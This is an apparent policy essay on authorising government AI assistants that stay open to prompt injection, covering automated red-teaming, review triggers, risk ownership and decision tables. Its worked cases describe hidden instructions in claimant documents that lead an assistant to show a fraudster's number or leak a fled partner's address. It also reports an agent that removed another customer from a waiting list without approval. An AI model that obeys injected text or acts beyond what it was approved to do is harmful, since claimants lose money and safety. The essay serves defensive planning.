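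The risk from prompt injection can change even when the system and its use do not. In CAISI's hijacking tests, the new attacks succeeded about seven times as often as the old ones against the same model and tools. An agency that used such an agent and followed FedRAMP's advice would have had no reason to review the entry, because its own use had not changed and the provider had added nothing.

FedRAMP also requires providers to keep tracking, evaluating and mitigating every detected vulnerability, including accepted ones. A diligent provider would raise a vulnerability's rating when attacks improved. But the rating mainly reflects impact, so a provider may see no reason to change it if attacks become seven times as successful and the possible damage stays the same. Even if the provider did raise the rating, an agency whose software filters the report for new entries would miss the change.

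The advice therefore does not suit prompt injection, although its aim of saving staff time is sound. The agency needs measurements that show when the entry has become more serious, rather than a person to reread it each month. FedRAMP allows this because it ties the frequency of an agency's reviews to the expectations in the agency's own authorisation. The official can write the measurements into the conditions of the ATO.

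### Automated red teams

The most important measurement is how well the system resists current attacks, and it has to be repeated. In August 2026, Carroll, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed using AI agents for this. Once a system had met a set of critical controls, officials would stop treating the rest of NIST's catalogue as a checklist. Instead, AI agents would attack the system continuously and without warning while it was in use. Programmes would pay for this from a fixed percentage of their budgets or a separate line in their cost estimates.

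Carroll's main reason for using agents is the shortage of skilled assessors, who could then spend their time checking and directing the agents. Carroll also warns that staff may trust the results too readily or stop thinking for themselves, that the results may be wrong, and that the agents need guardrails so they don't act against the systems they test. But Carroll argues that the current process already has similar weaknesses, because assessors who don't understand a technology fall back on checklists.

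The proposal suits prompt injection better than most weaknesses, because an attack's success rate may change several times between yearly penetration tests, and an automated attacker could measure it every night. Tests by Kurakin and colleagues showed that automated attackers have become good enough to matter.

A test in which no attack succeeds would still prove little. People can succeed where an automated search fails, as they did in Nasr and colleagues' competition, so the official should treat the measured attack success rate as a minimum. The rate also becomes less informative if the vendor trains its model against the same attacker, so the agency should change the attacker periodically and pay skilled people to attack the system too. Davies's instruction calls for a record of the models and versions used to test software, and the agency would need the same record here to tell whether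 a better score came from a stronger assistant or a weaker attacker.

The attacking agents also create risks. An agent that tests the live benefits assistant might redirect a real person's payments, so the agency should give it invented claimants with dummy accounts. The agent also reads the assistant's output, which may include a real attacker's text, and an injection in that text could hijack it. By then the agent may hold a collection of working attacks. Carroll raises a similar worry about a related proposal for an agent to gather vulnerability data from across government. An attacking agent should have no way to communicate with the outside world, and it should store its successful attacks where it cannot read them back.

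The results can meet FedRAMP's standard for telemetry even though a model wrote the attacks. Ordinary code can check, for example, whether a fictional claimant's bank account changed, which is a matter of fact. An agency should require this kind of scoring wherever the harm is an action. If the harm is a misleading summary, the agency will need people to judge at least a sample of the summaries.

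Two parts of Carroll's plan would be unsafe for language models. Attack tests can supplement the remaining controls but should not replace them, because limits on what the assistant can reach are the best protection when an attack succeeds. Carroll urges the defence department to publish its list of critical controls, and until it does, outsiders cannot check whether the list includes those limits. Carroll also suggests automatically removing systems whose owners fail to resolve known vulnerabilities. Applied literally, this would remove every system with a language model, since nobody can resolve prompt injection.

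### Triggers for reopening the decision

An authorisation can name the events that reopen it, and these triggers work better when a clerk or a short program can tell whether they have occurred. "Any significant change" is hard to check in this way. Carroll points out that nobody has defined "significant" precisely, so a programme manager with an urgent update may decide that it doesn't count. FedRAMP's categories leave similar room for argument about a new model version. A provider that releases one every month could call it a routine recurring change, while another provider could call it transformative, meaning it brings substantive new risks and needs in-depth assessment.

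Reopening the decision should not always require a full reauthorisation. Newer models often resist attacks better, but agencies would stay on older, weaker ones if every new version meant months of paperwork. It is enough for ordinary code to restrict the assistant immediately and for staff to run the tests. The official needs to decide again only if the new version fails the tests or the possible damage has grown.

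Test thresholds need to allow for chance. Suppose the official accepted a 1% success rate for minor harms such as misfiled emails, and the agency makes 1,000 reasonably independent attempts each month. The agency should expect about 10 successes a month. A threshold of 20 would produce a false alarm in roughly one month in 300, and would catch a doubling of the rate in about half of all months and a tripling in almost every month. For serious harms, which ordinary code is supposed to prevent completely, the threshold is a single success.

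The table applies this to the benefits assistant. The numbers are illustrative, and each agency would have to set its own.

| Trigger | Measurable form | First response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The version that the provider's service reports differs from the one in the authorisation, or the provider announces a change | The assistant only sorts emails until the new version passes the attack tests |
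| New tool | A nightly export of the assistant's tools and permissions differs from the approved list by any entry | Software disables the addition until the official approves it |
| New data source | The assistant can open a folder, database or type of personal data that is not on the approved list, or 20% more records than at the last review | Staff remove the access or send the official a new estimate of the worst case |
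| Test threshold crossed | 20 successes in 1,000 monthly attempts at minor harms, or one success at leaking records or redirecting a payment | Software switches off the affected ability, and the official decides whether to restore it |
| Incident elsewhere | The vendor, CISA or a named researcher reports a successful injection against another system that runs the same model | Staff try the attack on a test copy within two working days, and one serious success reopens the decision |
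| More refused calls | Safeguards refuse three times the usual weekly number of tool calls | Staff read the emails behind the refusals and report any attack to the official |
| No other trigger | 90 days have passed since the last review | The official reviews the test results and confirms or withdraws the acceptance |

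## Deciding who owns the risk

Nearly every trigger for the benefits assistant can lead to a decision by "the official". That person needs to understand the risk, have the authority to accept it, and be able to do something about it. A system's risk owner answers for the risk while the system runs. In some countries this is the same person who approves the system, and in others it is someone else.

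The choice of risk owner matters more for a permanent vulnerability than for one that can be patched. An unsuitable owner would hold the risk from an unpatched server for a few weeks, but would hold the assistant's prompt injection risk until the agency retires the assistant.

### Who may sign in the United States

According to Carroll, US law makes the head of each agency and its chief information officer responsible for protecting the agency's systems. Outside firms may assess the risks, but only the government can accept them. A vendor therefore cannot accept the risk of prompt injection on an agency's behalf, regardless of the contract's terms.

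Under the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), Instruction 8510.01, an authorising official may let a representative determine the risk and choose the response to it, but may not delegate the authorisation decision. Officials must be government personnel with training and relevant expertise in the technology, and their annual appraisals cover this role. They can downgrade or revoke an authorisation at any time. The new Risk Management Construct has not formally replaced this instruction, which was still on the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* list in September 2026.

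Under the Air Force's definition of an authorisation, the official explicitly accepts the risk to "individuals, other organizations, and the Nation" as well as to the Air Force (quoted in Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025, *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process*). By the same logic, an official who authorises the benefits assistant accepts a risk to claimants' money and medical records.

### Sending a high risk upwards

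When the risk is rated "high" or "very high", defence rules require a more senior official, the chief information officer of that part of the department, to review the case before the authorising official issues the ATO. The chief information officer must record agreement or disagreement and give directions where they are merited. The authorising official still makes the decision and signs the ATO.

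The rule depends on the rating, and assessors can rate prompt injection low or high according to the period they consider. If a defence office ran the benefits assistant, the chief information officer might therefore never see the case unless the assessors assumed an attack would succeed.

Another option is to escalate a whole class of risk regardless of its rating. *JSIG* (2016) provides a precedent in its guidance for special access programmes, which are among the most tightly restricted US defence projects. Officials in the field had been free to adjust the standard controls to suit their systems. Senior leaders withdrew that freedom for three controls because they were no longer willing to accept the risk of "high volume data loss". Only the senior authorising official in each part of the department could grant an exception, and they could not delegate that power.

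A similar rule would suit language models. An agency could let local officials accept the risk of prompt injection in systems that only sort or summarise, but require a senior official to accept it for any system that reads strangers' text and can also move money or open many people's records. The agency would not need to estimate how likely an attack is to apply this rule.

### The waiver route for high-impact AI

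Civilian agencies have a second set of rules. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) known as M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as someone's rights, safety, job prospects or access to government services. The CV screener would qualify if recruiters mainly relied on its scores, even if a person made the final decision.

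Agencies must apply minimum practices to high-impact AI, including testing before deployment, monitoring, human oversight, a route of appeal and an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the person accepting the risk sees the reviewer's comments and signs. OMB wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to be able to accept such risks.

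The memorandum leaves existing security duties in place, so a high-impact system may have two signatures, one on the ATO and one on the AI impact assessment. If different people sign, each may assume that the other has dealt with prompt injection. The simplest remedy is to name both signatories in each document and state which of them owns that risk.

An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system only after determining in writing that following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must certify each waiver every year, and may revoke it at any time. The agency reports the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publishes a summary with its justification.

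These are good conditions for accepting a permanent weakness, but they don't apply to prompt injection. An agency needs a waiver only to skip a minimum practice, and no minimum practice requires a model to resist every injection. An agency can test the screener, find that hostile CVs sometimes work, record the result and still comply in full. The ordinary risk signature then covers the weakness, and OMB does not have to publish a summary of that decision.

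Agencies have hardly used waivers so far. The National Law Review reports that the National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances". FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done by the 3 April 2026 deadline. Most of the agencies did not mention waivers. The Energy Department had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos, although it did not class the tool as high-impact.

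An agency can also avoid the requirements by reclassifying a system. The Energy Department moved two products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, out of the high-impact category, which exempted them from the minimum practices. This may be correct under OMB's definition, since an office assistant's output is rarely the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But the definition concerns what people do with the output. EchoLeak showed that an attacker could use Microsoft 365 Copilot to steal data without anyone relying on its answers. For such products, the agency has to use the ATO to settle who owns the risk.

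The Chief AI Officer also has mixed duties. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", but they also decide whether a system may skip a safeguard. OMB requires them to have significant expertise in AI, so they may understand prompt injection better than the authorising official. They would make good advisers on the risk, but someone less committed to adoption should be able to overrule them.

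### The United Kingdom, Australia and Canada

The UK's Ministry of Defence began replacing accreditation with an approach called Secure by Design in 2023. Previously, an accreditor judged a system's security and granted a time-limited approval. Now the senior responsible owner, who answers for a project's results, and the delivery team must manage the security risk throughout the system's life. Specialists still advise and check, but the people who want the system remain responsible for its risk.

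The British model suits a permanent vulnerability in one respect, because the owner must keep considering the risk after the system is certified. The owner also knows what the system is for and what would be lost without it. But an owner who has promised ministers a faster benefits service is poorly placed to judge whether the assistant is too dangerous. An agency that takes this approach with a language model would benefit from keeping an outside veto, like the one Whitehall's technology chiefs used on the Windows XP renewal.

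Australia keeps a separate approval, in which an authorising officer decides whether the risks of running a system are acceptable. Under the country's Information Security Manual, this officer is normally the agency's chief information security officer or a delegate for systems classified up to SECRET. For TOP SECRET systems, it is the head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, or a delegate. The authorising officer is therefore likely to understand an attack better than a British project owner, but may know less about what happens to claimants when payments stop.

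Under the Australian rule, decisions also go to a higher authority when the information is more secret. A benefits assistant holds nothing TOP SECRET, so the decision would stay inside the agency however much money the assistant could redirect. The manual advises organisations that share a system to agree formally on who the authorising officer is, which would help the agencies that share the web-reading assistant.

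In Canada's security assessment and authorisation process, security staff assess the system, and an authoriser, usually a senior manager of the programme that depends on it, accepts the residual risk. Canada has had a separate rule for automated decisions about the public. As issued in 2019, it graded systems by their effect on people's rights, health and economic interests, and by how reversible that effect was. A department's most senior official had to approve systems at the third of four levels, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, had to approve those at the fourth.

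That ladder is the most useful of the three models for prompt injection, because it assigns decisions to more senior officials when people could suffer greater harm. It was designed for unfair or mistaken decisions, so an agency would have to add the harm that an attacker could do with the system's tools. The best arrangement for the benefits assistant is probably a combination of the models. The head of the payments service would own the risk, the chief information security officer could refuse it, and the head of the agency would decide on the risks of the worst harms.

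### What officials know and what they are rewarded for

In *Stewards of Mission Risk*, Stempfley, Letteer and Sienkiewicz (2026), all former defence officials, describe the authorising official as a "mission-risk executive" rather than a bureaucratic signature. Carroll writes that an official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff, and often lacks deep knowledge of the technology. The official then treats a complete and familiar-looking package as a sign that the system is secure.

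The workload alone could keep officials from doing the reviews that prompt injection requires. An official with 200 vulnerable systems, each reviewed every 90 days, would have about 800 reviews a year, or more than three every working day. An agency can make this manageable by having the official review only the systems that could do serious harm and letting staff review the rest.

Carroll argues that authorising officials are biased towards refusal and delay, because they may be blamed for a breach but are not responsible for the budget and do not bear the consequences of a late system. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died while software fixes awaited authorisation. Programme managers, by contrast, gain from delivering visible features on time.

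Programmes also look for an official who will take them on, which practitioners call "authorizing official shopping". The Air Force has had more than two dozen authorising officials, and the department has no central directory of them. Carroll says this encourages programmes to seek out officials who seem to have time, ask for less paperwork or apply less stringent assessments. Nobody has measured how common the practice is. With a language model, it could lead a programme to the official who asks the fewest questions about prompt injection before accepting the risk.

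Congress has recently pushed for faster authorisations. Section 1521 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year requires deadlines, a way to appeal when they are delayed and a written justification for each delay. It also requires reports to Congress twice a year on decisions, denials and the qualifications of the workforce. Carroll welcomes this as a correction to the bias towards refusal. But an official who wants another month to test attacks on a new agent may now have to explain the delay in writing, and Carroll mentions no similar duty to justify a quick approval. The reports on qualifications could partly make up for this if they showed how many officials had any experience with language models.

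Another response is to move decisions closer to the users. Porchia and Finkenstadt describe how the Air Force shifted from a central process, in which officials could be several layers away from the system, to one that gives more of the work to local cyber teams and operational leaders. Local staff will usually know better what an assistant does day to day, but they are less likely to know that many other offices have accepted the same weakness.

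### One signature and several suppliers

The idea of a single owner works best when that person can change the system. For the benefits assistant, control is spread across several parties:

| Party | What it controls | What it has agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, and when versions appear or are withdrawn | The terms of its contract |
| Cloud provider | The service around the model, its FedRAMP certification and its impact ratings | To keep mitigating vulnerabilities and report them monthly |
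| Benefits agency | The assistant's tools, data and users | The residual risk, through its official's signature |
| Claimants | Only what they send to the agency | Nothing |

The agency controls the most important part, because it needs no one's permission to remove the tool that changes bank accounts, so it is reasonable to hold the agency's official responsible for what a subverted model can reach.

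The official has much less control over how easily attackers can subvert the system. If the developer withdraws the version that the agency tested, the official can revoke the authorisation but cannot bring the old version back. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* reports that agencies' contracts must let them regularly monitor and evaluate an AI system. OMB also encourages agencies to require vendors to mitigate new risks and correct changes in a model's performance. For a system like this one, the contract should also require advance notice of new versions and a period in which the old one stays available. An official who cannot get those terms should accept less risk, because they have less control over it.

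The cloud provider's certification can also blur who is responsible. The agency's official must still decide whether to accept a risk, even if the provider has labeled it "accepted" or the developer has disclosed it in a system card.

The claimants are in the weakest position, because they may have no way to claim benefits without using the assistant. One can defend accepting the risk for them without their consent, since governments routinely accept risks for the public, for example when they set speed limits, and could do very little if every affected person had to consent. But few claimants will ever see an authorisation package, so most cannot argue about it as they could about a speed limit.

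OMB's rules give some protection to people affected by decisions made with high-impact AI, who must have access to a timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal. A claimant whose claim the assistant wrongly closed could use this, but one whose medical history an attacker copied could not, because there is no decision to appeal. An agency that accepts such a risk for other people could at least publish a plain description of it and decide beforehand how it will compensate them. The Department of Defense already requires officials to tell a system's operators about the possible effects of risks that are not fully mitigated, and the public is equally entitled to be told.

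### Many small acceptances

Suppose 40 agencies run assistants on the same model, and each official accepts a 5% yearly chance of a serious prompt injection. Each decision might be defensible on its own, but across the government an average of two agencies would be affected each year. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one agency is affected in a given year is 1 − 0.95^40, about 87%.

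Successful attacks on the 40 assistants probably aren't independent, because the assistants share a model. In the extreme case, the same attack compromises all 40 in one year out of 20, and none are compromised in the other 19. The average is still two compromised assistants a year, but in the bad year benefits, tax and immigration offices would all switch off their assistants in the same week, which would be a national emergency. None of the 40 officials accepted that outcome or had the authority to accept it.

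Spreading agencies across several models would reduce this risk but not remove it, because different models tend to fail on the same tasks.

The Department of Defense has bodies that could own such a total. One committee identifies and manages risks to the whole department and can accept a risk on the department's behalf. A working group under it is the forum for "community risk", the risk that one organisation's system creates for others connected to it. Officials who disagree with the working group can appeal to the committee. These bodies could therefore consider a shared weakness, but only if somebody recognises it as shared and brings it to them.

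Once the committee has accepted a risk for the department, an organisation that receives the system is not allowed to refuse to deploy it. This makes sense for a standard email service but is harder to defend for an agent, because the receiving organisation may hold data that the committee never considered.

OMB has created a council of Chief AI Officers for civilian agencies. The council's listed duties include coordinating the use of AI and sharing templates, but not adding up the risks that agencies have accepted. CISA comes closest to owning a shared risk, for example through its order on unsupported edge devices.

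The government could start by expanding the inventory of AI uses that OMB already requires most agencies to publish every year. If each entry listed the model, the types of outside text it reads and the worst harm its tools allow, OMB or CISA could see how many agencies would be exposed to a single attack. They could also limit that number for the most dangerous uses. Publishing these details would help attackers choose targets, so agencies might have to include them only in the version they send to OMB.

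Somebody also needs authority to act when an attack spreads. CISA can order civilian agencies to disconnect a product in an emergency. For a language model, CISA could prepare in advance a milder order that restricts every affected assistant to reading and sorting until the agencies have tested it.

### Relying on another body's approval

Reciprocity means accepting another organisation's security assessment instead of repeating it. It could reduce the number of separate judgements about the same model, and defence policy has favoured it for years. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Reciprocity*, a memorandum based on the 2014 version of Instruction 8510.01, quotes a policy that "presumes acceptance" of existing test results and authorisation documents. The department also requires offices to share security documentation so that officials elsewhere can make their own credible decisions.

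In practice, officials often start again. Carroll gives three reasons:

1. Officials ask for different controls and paperwork, even for similar systems.
2. Packages are hard to find, harder to get access to, and difficult to compare with a new use.
3. Officials gain little by relying on someone else's work.

Porchia and Finkenstadt add that in 2023 GAO found the department had only partly carried out a recommendation to create a reciprocity process.

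Carroll proposes replacing this with a "presumption of adequacy" for defined classes of defence and intelligence systems. If a system met published critical controls and had a valid ATO from any defence or intelligence official, every military service could use it immediately. AI agents would keep attacking the system to reveal new risks. A "no list" would exclude the most sensitive platforms, such as nuclear command systems and nuclear submarines, and an official who wanted to add a system to the list would have to argue for it.

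The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the department, suggested a less cautious approach that would drop compliance checks before authorisation and make vendors pay if something goes wrong. Carroll objects that a financial penalty cannot repair a leak of sensitive data or the loss of a critical system.

The presumption would save a lot of work. A second official who knows little about language models may add months of delay without finding anything that the first one missed. But Carroll acknowledges that the proposal depends heavily on the automated attacks, so it shares their weaknesses. Carroll also says that a new unit may use a system differently enough to make the original risk assessment completely outdated.

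That last difficulty is severe for language models. Suppose the Air Force authorises an assistant that answers questions from published manuals, and an Army unit then connects it to personnel records and email. An injection that could only produce a wrong answer before can now leak soldiers' home addresses. The Air Force's official never accepted that risk, and the Army's official might not have considered it under the presumption.

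Seeking out a lenient official would also become more rewarding. At present, such an official can approve a system for one mission. If that approval let every service use the system, the most lenient official in the department could in effect decide for all of them.

A narrower presumption, closer to NIST's "authorization to use", would keep much of the benefit. Agencies could accept one another's evidence about the model and the shared code, including attack results, without retesting either. A local official would still approve the tools, the data and the people who may send text to the assistant. If a unit changed none of these, the local decision might take an afternoon.

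### What the ownership record should name

The agency can answer these questions on one page attached to the authorisation. For the benefits assistant, the first entry would name a person, such as the head of the payments service, rather than a committee or "the business". The page would also name a deputy to cover holidays and the security officer who reviewed the risk and had the authority to refuse it.

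The limit of that person's authority is easiest to apply when the record lists the harms they may accept. The head of payments, for example, might be allowed to accept misfiled emails and the occasional misleading summary, but the head of the agency would have to sign off on letting the system change bank accounts or open claims in bulk. If someone later wanted to add a tool that could do either, the record would already show that the head of payments could not approve it alone.

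The acceptance should have an expiry date even if the ATO has none. It should also lapse when the owner changes jobs, because a successor who inherits the risk may not know about it. The new owner would read the latest attack results and either sign a new acceptance or restrict the assistant.

Finally, the record should specify who can switch the assistant off, at any hour and without the vendor's consent. This person may be a duty officer, like the watch officer in the defence department's Construct, rather than the owner. The owner should be able to turn it back on. To check that the off switch is usable, the agency could switch the assistant off for a day each year and see whether its staff can still handle the 2,000 emails.

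## Deciding whether to authorise, restrict or refuse

Once the agency has named an owner for the risk, someone has to decide whether the system may run. The framework offers a yes or a no, but an official can attach conditions to a yes, which leaves four practical choices:

1. Refuse the system.
2. Authorise a narrower use than the one proposed.
3. Authorise the proposed use with conditions and an end date.
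4. Authorise it in full, with only the ordinary security requirements.

Many conditions of authorisation only change how staff behave around the system. For a permanent weakness, narrowing the permitted use is usually more valuable because it limits what the system can do, even when staff are tired or new.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes similar outcomes for AI in general. Assessors would score a system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and would approve it only if every score reached its threshold. This rule is useful for prompt injection because a low attack success rate could not make up for a missing off switch. The scores are harder to defend. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, so someone would have to reverse that scale before a high score could count in a system's favour.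 Nobody has a sound way to score a model's resistance to future attackers out of 100, so it is safer to use questions that an engineer can answer with yes or no.

### Three questions

An official can decide most cases by asking whether the model reads text from outsiders, whether it can reach sensitive data, and whether it can act or send information out. These questions resemble Meta's Rule of Two, but that rule only sets a limit, and an official needs a decision for each combination of answers. The table suggests a starting point for each.

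| Reads outsiders' text | Reaches sensitive data | Acts or sends out | Starting decision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Authorise in full | Answers staff questions from the agency's own manuals |
| No | Yes | No | Authorise in full | Searches budget papers that only staff write |
| No | No | Yes | Authorise in full if staff can undo its mistakes | Books meeting rooms |
| No | Yes | Yes | Authorise with conditions that keep outside text away | Updates leave records when a manager asks |
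| Yes | No | No | Authorise with conditions, such as checks against the original text | Summarises public comments for staff |
| Yes | Yes | No | Authorise with conditions and an end date, usually for less data | Scores CVs |
| Yes | No | Yes | Authorise a narrower use, limited to actions staff can undo | Publishes summaries of public comments |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Refuse, unless ordinary code prevents the worst results | The benefits assistant as first proposed |

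The answer to the first question is yes if anyone outside the agency could have written any part of what the model reads. Officials can easily get this wrong. For example, a search tool for internal files may read outside text because the files may include letters from the public.

For the second question, data is sensitive if the person who wrote the hostile text has no right to see it. A claimant's medical history is therefore sensitive when the text comes from anyone who writes to the agency other than that claimant.

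The third answer is yes if the system can open a web address, because the address can carry data. It is a qualified no if the system cannot send anything itself but a person routinely passes on its output. That person is then the outbound channel, so the protection depends on how carefully they read the output before passing it on.

The table leaves out how well the model resists attacks. A more resistant model may justify lighter conditions within a row, but it should not move a system out of the last row, since the next version may be less resistant and attackers will keep improving. The table's categories are also crude. "Sensitive" covers both a staff telephone list and a register of people in witness protection, so an official will sometimes have good reason to be stricter or more lenient than the starting decision.

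### When an agency cannot tolerate the remaining risk

David C advises that a language model may be a poor fit for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The post does not define "cannot tolerate", and almost any official can claim to tolerate a risk that has not yet caused harm.

One way to make the phrase practical is to suppose that a single attack succeeds during the authorisation, with every safeguard working as designed. The agency cannot tolerate the risk if any of these is true:

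1. Nobody could undo the harm or fairly compensate the people who suffered it.
2. The harm would probably reach many people before staff noticed.
3. The agency could not do its work with the system switched off.
4. Nobody with the authority to accept that harm is willing to sign for it.

A misfiled email passes all four tests. Leaking the address of someone hiding from a violent partner fails the first, even if the agency pays compensation afterwards. The third test matters because an agency that depends completely on its assistant will have to keep running it during an attack. The fourth rules out systems that nobody will take responsibility for, however much people want them.

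An agency can patch an ordinary database, and it has to keep its records somewhere. It rarely has to let a language model read them, because people or ordinary software can usually do the same work more slowly. These differences matter if a critic objects that governments would fail this test with databases too, since those also hold secrets that nobody can take back once they leak.

Comparing the model with the alternative can also favour authorising it. If a backlog of unread emails is leaving claimants without money for food, refusing to authorise the assistant also harms people, and an official may reasonably accept more risk than usual. The official should record that reason so that the extra risk is no longer accepted once the backlog is cleared.

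### Drafting replies for staff to send

The benefits agency could ask for three versions of its assistant. The first receives one email and the agency's published guidance, and drafts a reply. A caseworker adds the personal details and sends the letter. This version therefore reads untrusted text in the email, but it cannot open any claim or send anything itself.

The most likely harm comes through an honest claimant. Suppose a claimant forwards a letter from a bogus adviser, who has hidden an instruction in it telling the AI system to recommend a telephone number for "faster payment". If the caseworker doesn't notice the number, the claimant receives a fraudster's details under the agency's name.

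The official should authorise this version for 12 months, on these conditions:

- Each email goes to a fresh session with no tools.
- Ordinary code removes every link, telephone number and account number that is not on the agency's own list.
- The caseworker sees the original email, including any hidden text, beside the draft.
- The agency adds fake hostile emails to the queue each month and counts how many bad drafts staff send.

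A plain risk acceptance could read:

> I allow the assistant to draft replies for 12 months. Someone who writes to us can make it produce a misleading draft, and nobody knows how to rule this out. A caseworker may miss the mistake, and a claimant could lose money or miss a deadline. I accept this because staff read every draft and we can correct a wrong letter. I will stop the drafting if staff send more than one in ten of the bad drafts in our monthly test.
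>
> Head of the payments service

One in ten is only an example. The official should choose the actual figure before the first test, so that it is not chosen to defend a result.

### Searching all case files

In the second version, a caseworker asks a question in ordinary language and the assistant searches every claimant's file for the answer. It has no email tool and cannot change anything. The files are full of letters, medical reports and attachments from outsiders, so the first two answers are yes, even though the project team might describe the assistant as an internal tool that reads internal documents.

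Suppose a claimant is looking for a former partner who has fled. The claimant uploads a document containing a hidden instruction for the assistant to find the partner's address and include it in any letter about the claim. A caseworker asks the assistant to prepare the facts for a routine letter, sees an address among them and assumes it belongs there. The caseworker then sends the letter with the address in it, so the address is disclosed even though the assistant sent nothing itself.

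This harm fails the first test of tolerance, so the official should refuse the search of all files and authorise a search of only the claim the caseworker has open. Ordinary code would select the file and clear the session when the caseworker moves to another claim. The attack would then fail because the assistant could not open the partner's file. If the couple once claimed jointly, the agency would have to separate their records first.

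Caseworkers could no longer ask the assistant some useful questions, such as which other claims use the same bank account, but an ordinary database query can answer that one without a model. For questions that require reading thousands of letters, the agency could use the map-reduce pattern, which keeps each file separate.

Other conditions would limit the harm from false answers. The assistant's replies would contain no live links or images, and staff would have to open the original document before they reduced or stopped a payment. The permission would last 12 months.

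> I refuse the request to search all case files. I allow the assistant to search the one claim that a caseworker has open. A document in that claim can make it give a false answer, and the claimant could lose payments until we put the mistake right. I accept that risk for 12 months. I do not accept any risk that it shows one claimant's file to another, and the software must prevent this. Anyone who wants it to open more than one file must ask the head of the agency.
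>
> Head of the payments service

Because the use is narrower, the head of payments can sign for it without the head of the agency.

### Changing payment records

The answer to all three questions is yes for the third version, which reads emails from the public and changes the bank account on a claim. The agency estimated the chance of a successful attack in a year at anywhere from 1% to near certainty. Even 1% is little reassurance, because a diverted benefit could lead to an eviction that repaying the money would not undo.

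The official should refuse. Having a caseworker approve each change would help if the caseworker telephoned the claimant every time, but the caseworker would then be doing the work that the assistant was meant to save.

The agency can keep most of the benefit by letting claimants change the account themselves after they log in. The assistant would only choose the standard letter that links to the login page, and ordinary code would send it. A fraudster who has stolen a claimant's password could still redirect the money, but that risk would exist even without the assistant.

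> I refuse permission for the assistant to change payment records. Anyone who can email us might use it to send a claimant's money elsewhere, and the claimant could lose their home before we found out. I allow it to choose our standard letter about changing a bank account. An attacker may make it choose the wrong letter, so a genuine request could wait until the claimant contacts us again. I accept that delay for 12 months.
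>
> Head of the agency

### Advice from six security agencies

In May 2026, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States issued joint advice on agents with one security agency each from the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Their central recommendation, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

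One of their scenarios resembles the third benefits assistant. An organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent acts under its own identity.

The agencies want a system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. They tell organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping a process that has little value.

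This advice supports refusing the third version, but it is stricter than the decision on the second. Claimants' files are sensitive, so the advice, taken literally, would rule out even the search of a single claim if that tool counts as an agent. That reading would also keep agents out of much government work. The single-claim search is still defensible because ordinary code chooses the file, but an official who departs from the advice of six agencies should record why.

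Two of their recommendations have limits against prompt injection. They suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy, but the same injected text often works on different models. They also recommend giving an agent little access at first and expanding it as the agent proves reliable. This is a good way to find accidental failures, but it is less useful against attackers, who may wait until the system can reach something worth stealing.

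The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice in August after an agent caused a problem without any attacker involved. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports that the agent removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. An agent with write access to payment records could make the same kind of mistake even when none of the emails it reads are malicious.

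### GenAI.mil

Governments have deployed language models on a very large scale. In December 2025, the US defence department opened GenAI.mil, its portal to commercial chatbots, with Google's Gemini. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quoted an official who said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day. A day later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from another official.

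The first two of the three questions are easy to answer for GenAI.mil. The Department of War announced at launch that Gemini would ground its answers in Google Search, so the model reads text that anyone can publish. The tools are also approved for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information.

The third answer is less clear. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that personnel built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, with no programming skill required. However, one account on the news site DefenseScoop of using the GenAI.mil portal describes agents that can draw only on public sources and uploaded files and cannot reach email or the department's shared document system. If that limit still holds, the portal belongs in the same row as the CV screener, and authorising it with conditions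 is reasonable.

Officials have said very little in public about prompt injection. When asked about safeguards, an official told Breaking Defense that the Level 5 authorisation shows the system "meets rigorous security controls". But eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* points out that this approval concerns the environment and the information in it, and does not establish that a model suits a particular task. A news report on the website of JTNC, a military networking centre, said the press release about adding ChatGPT addressed no specific security concerns. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform* mentioned prompt injection at the launch, but attributed the warning to experts. The office that owns GenAI.mil did not answer detailed questions from DefenseScoop.

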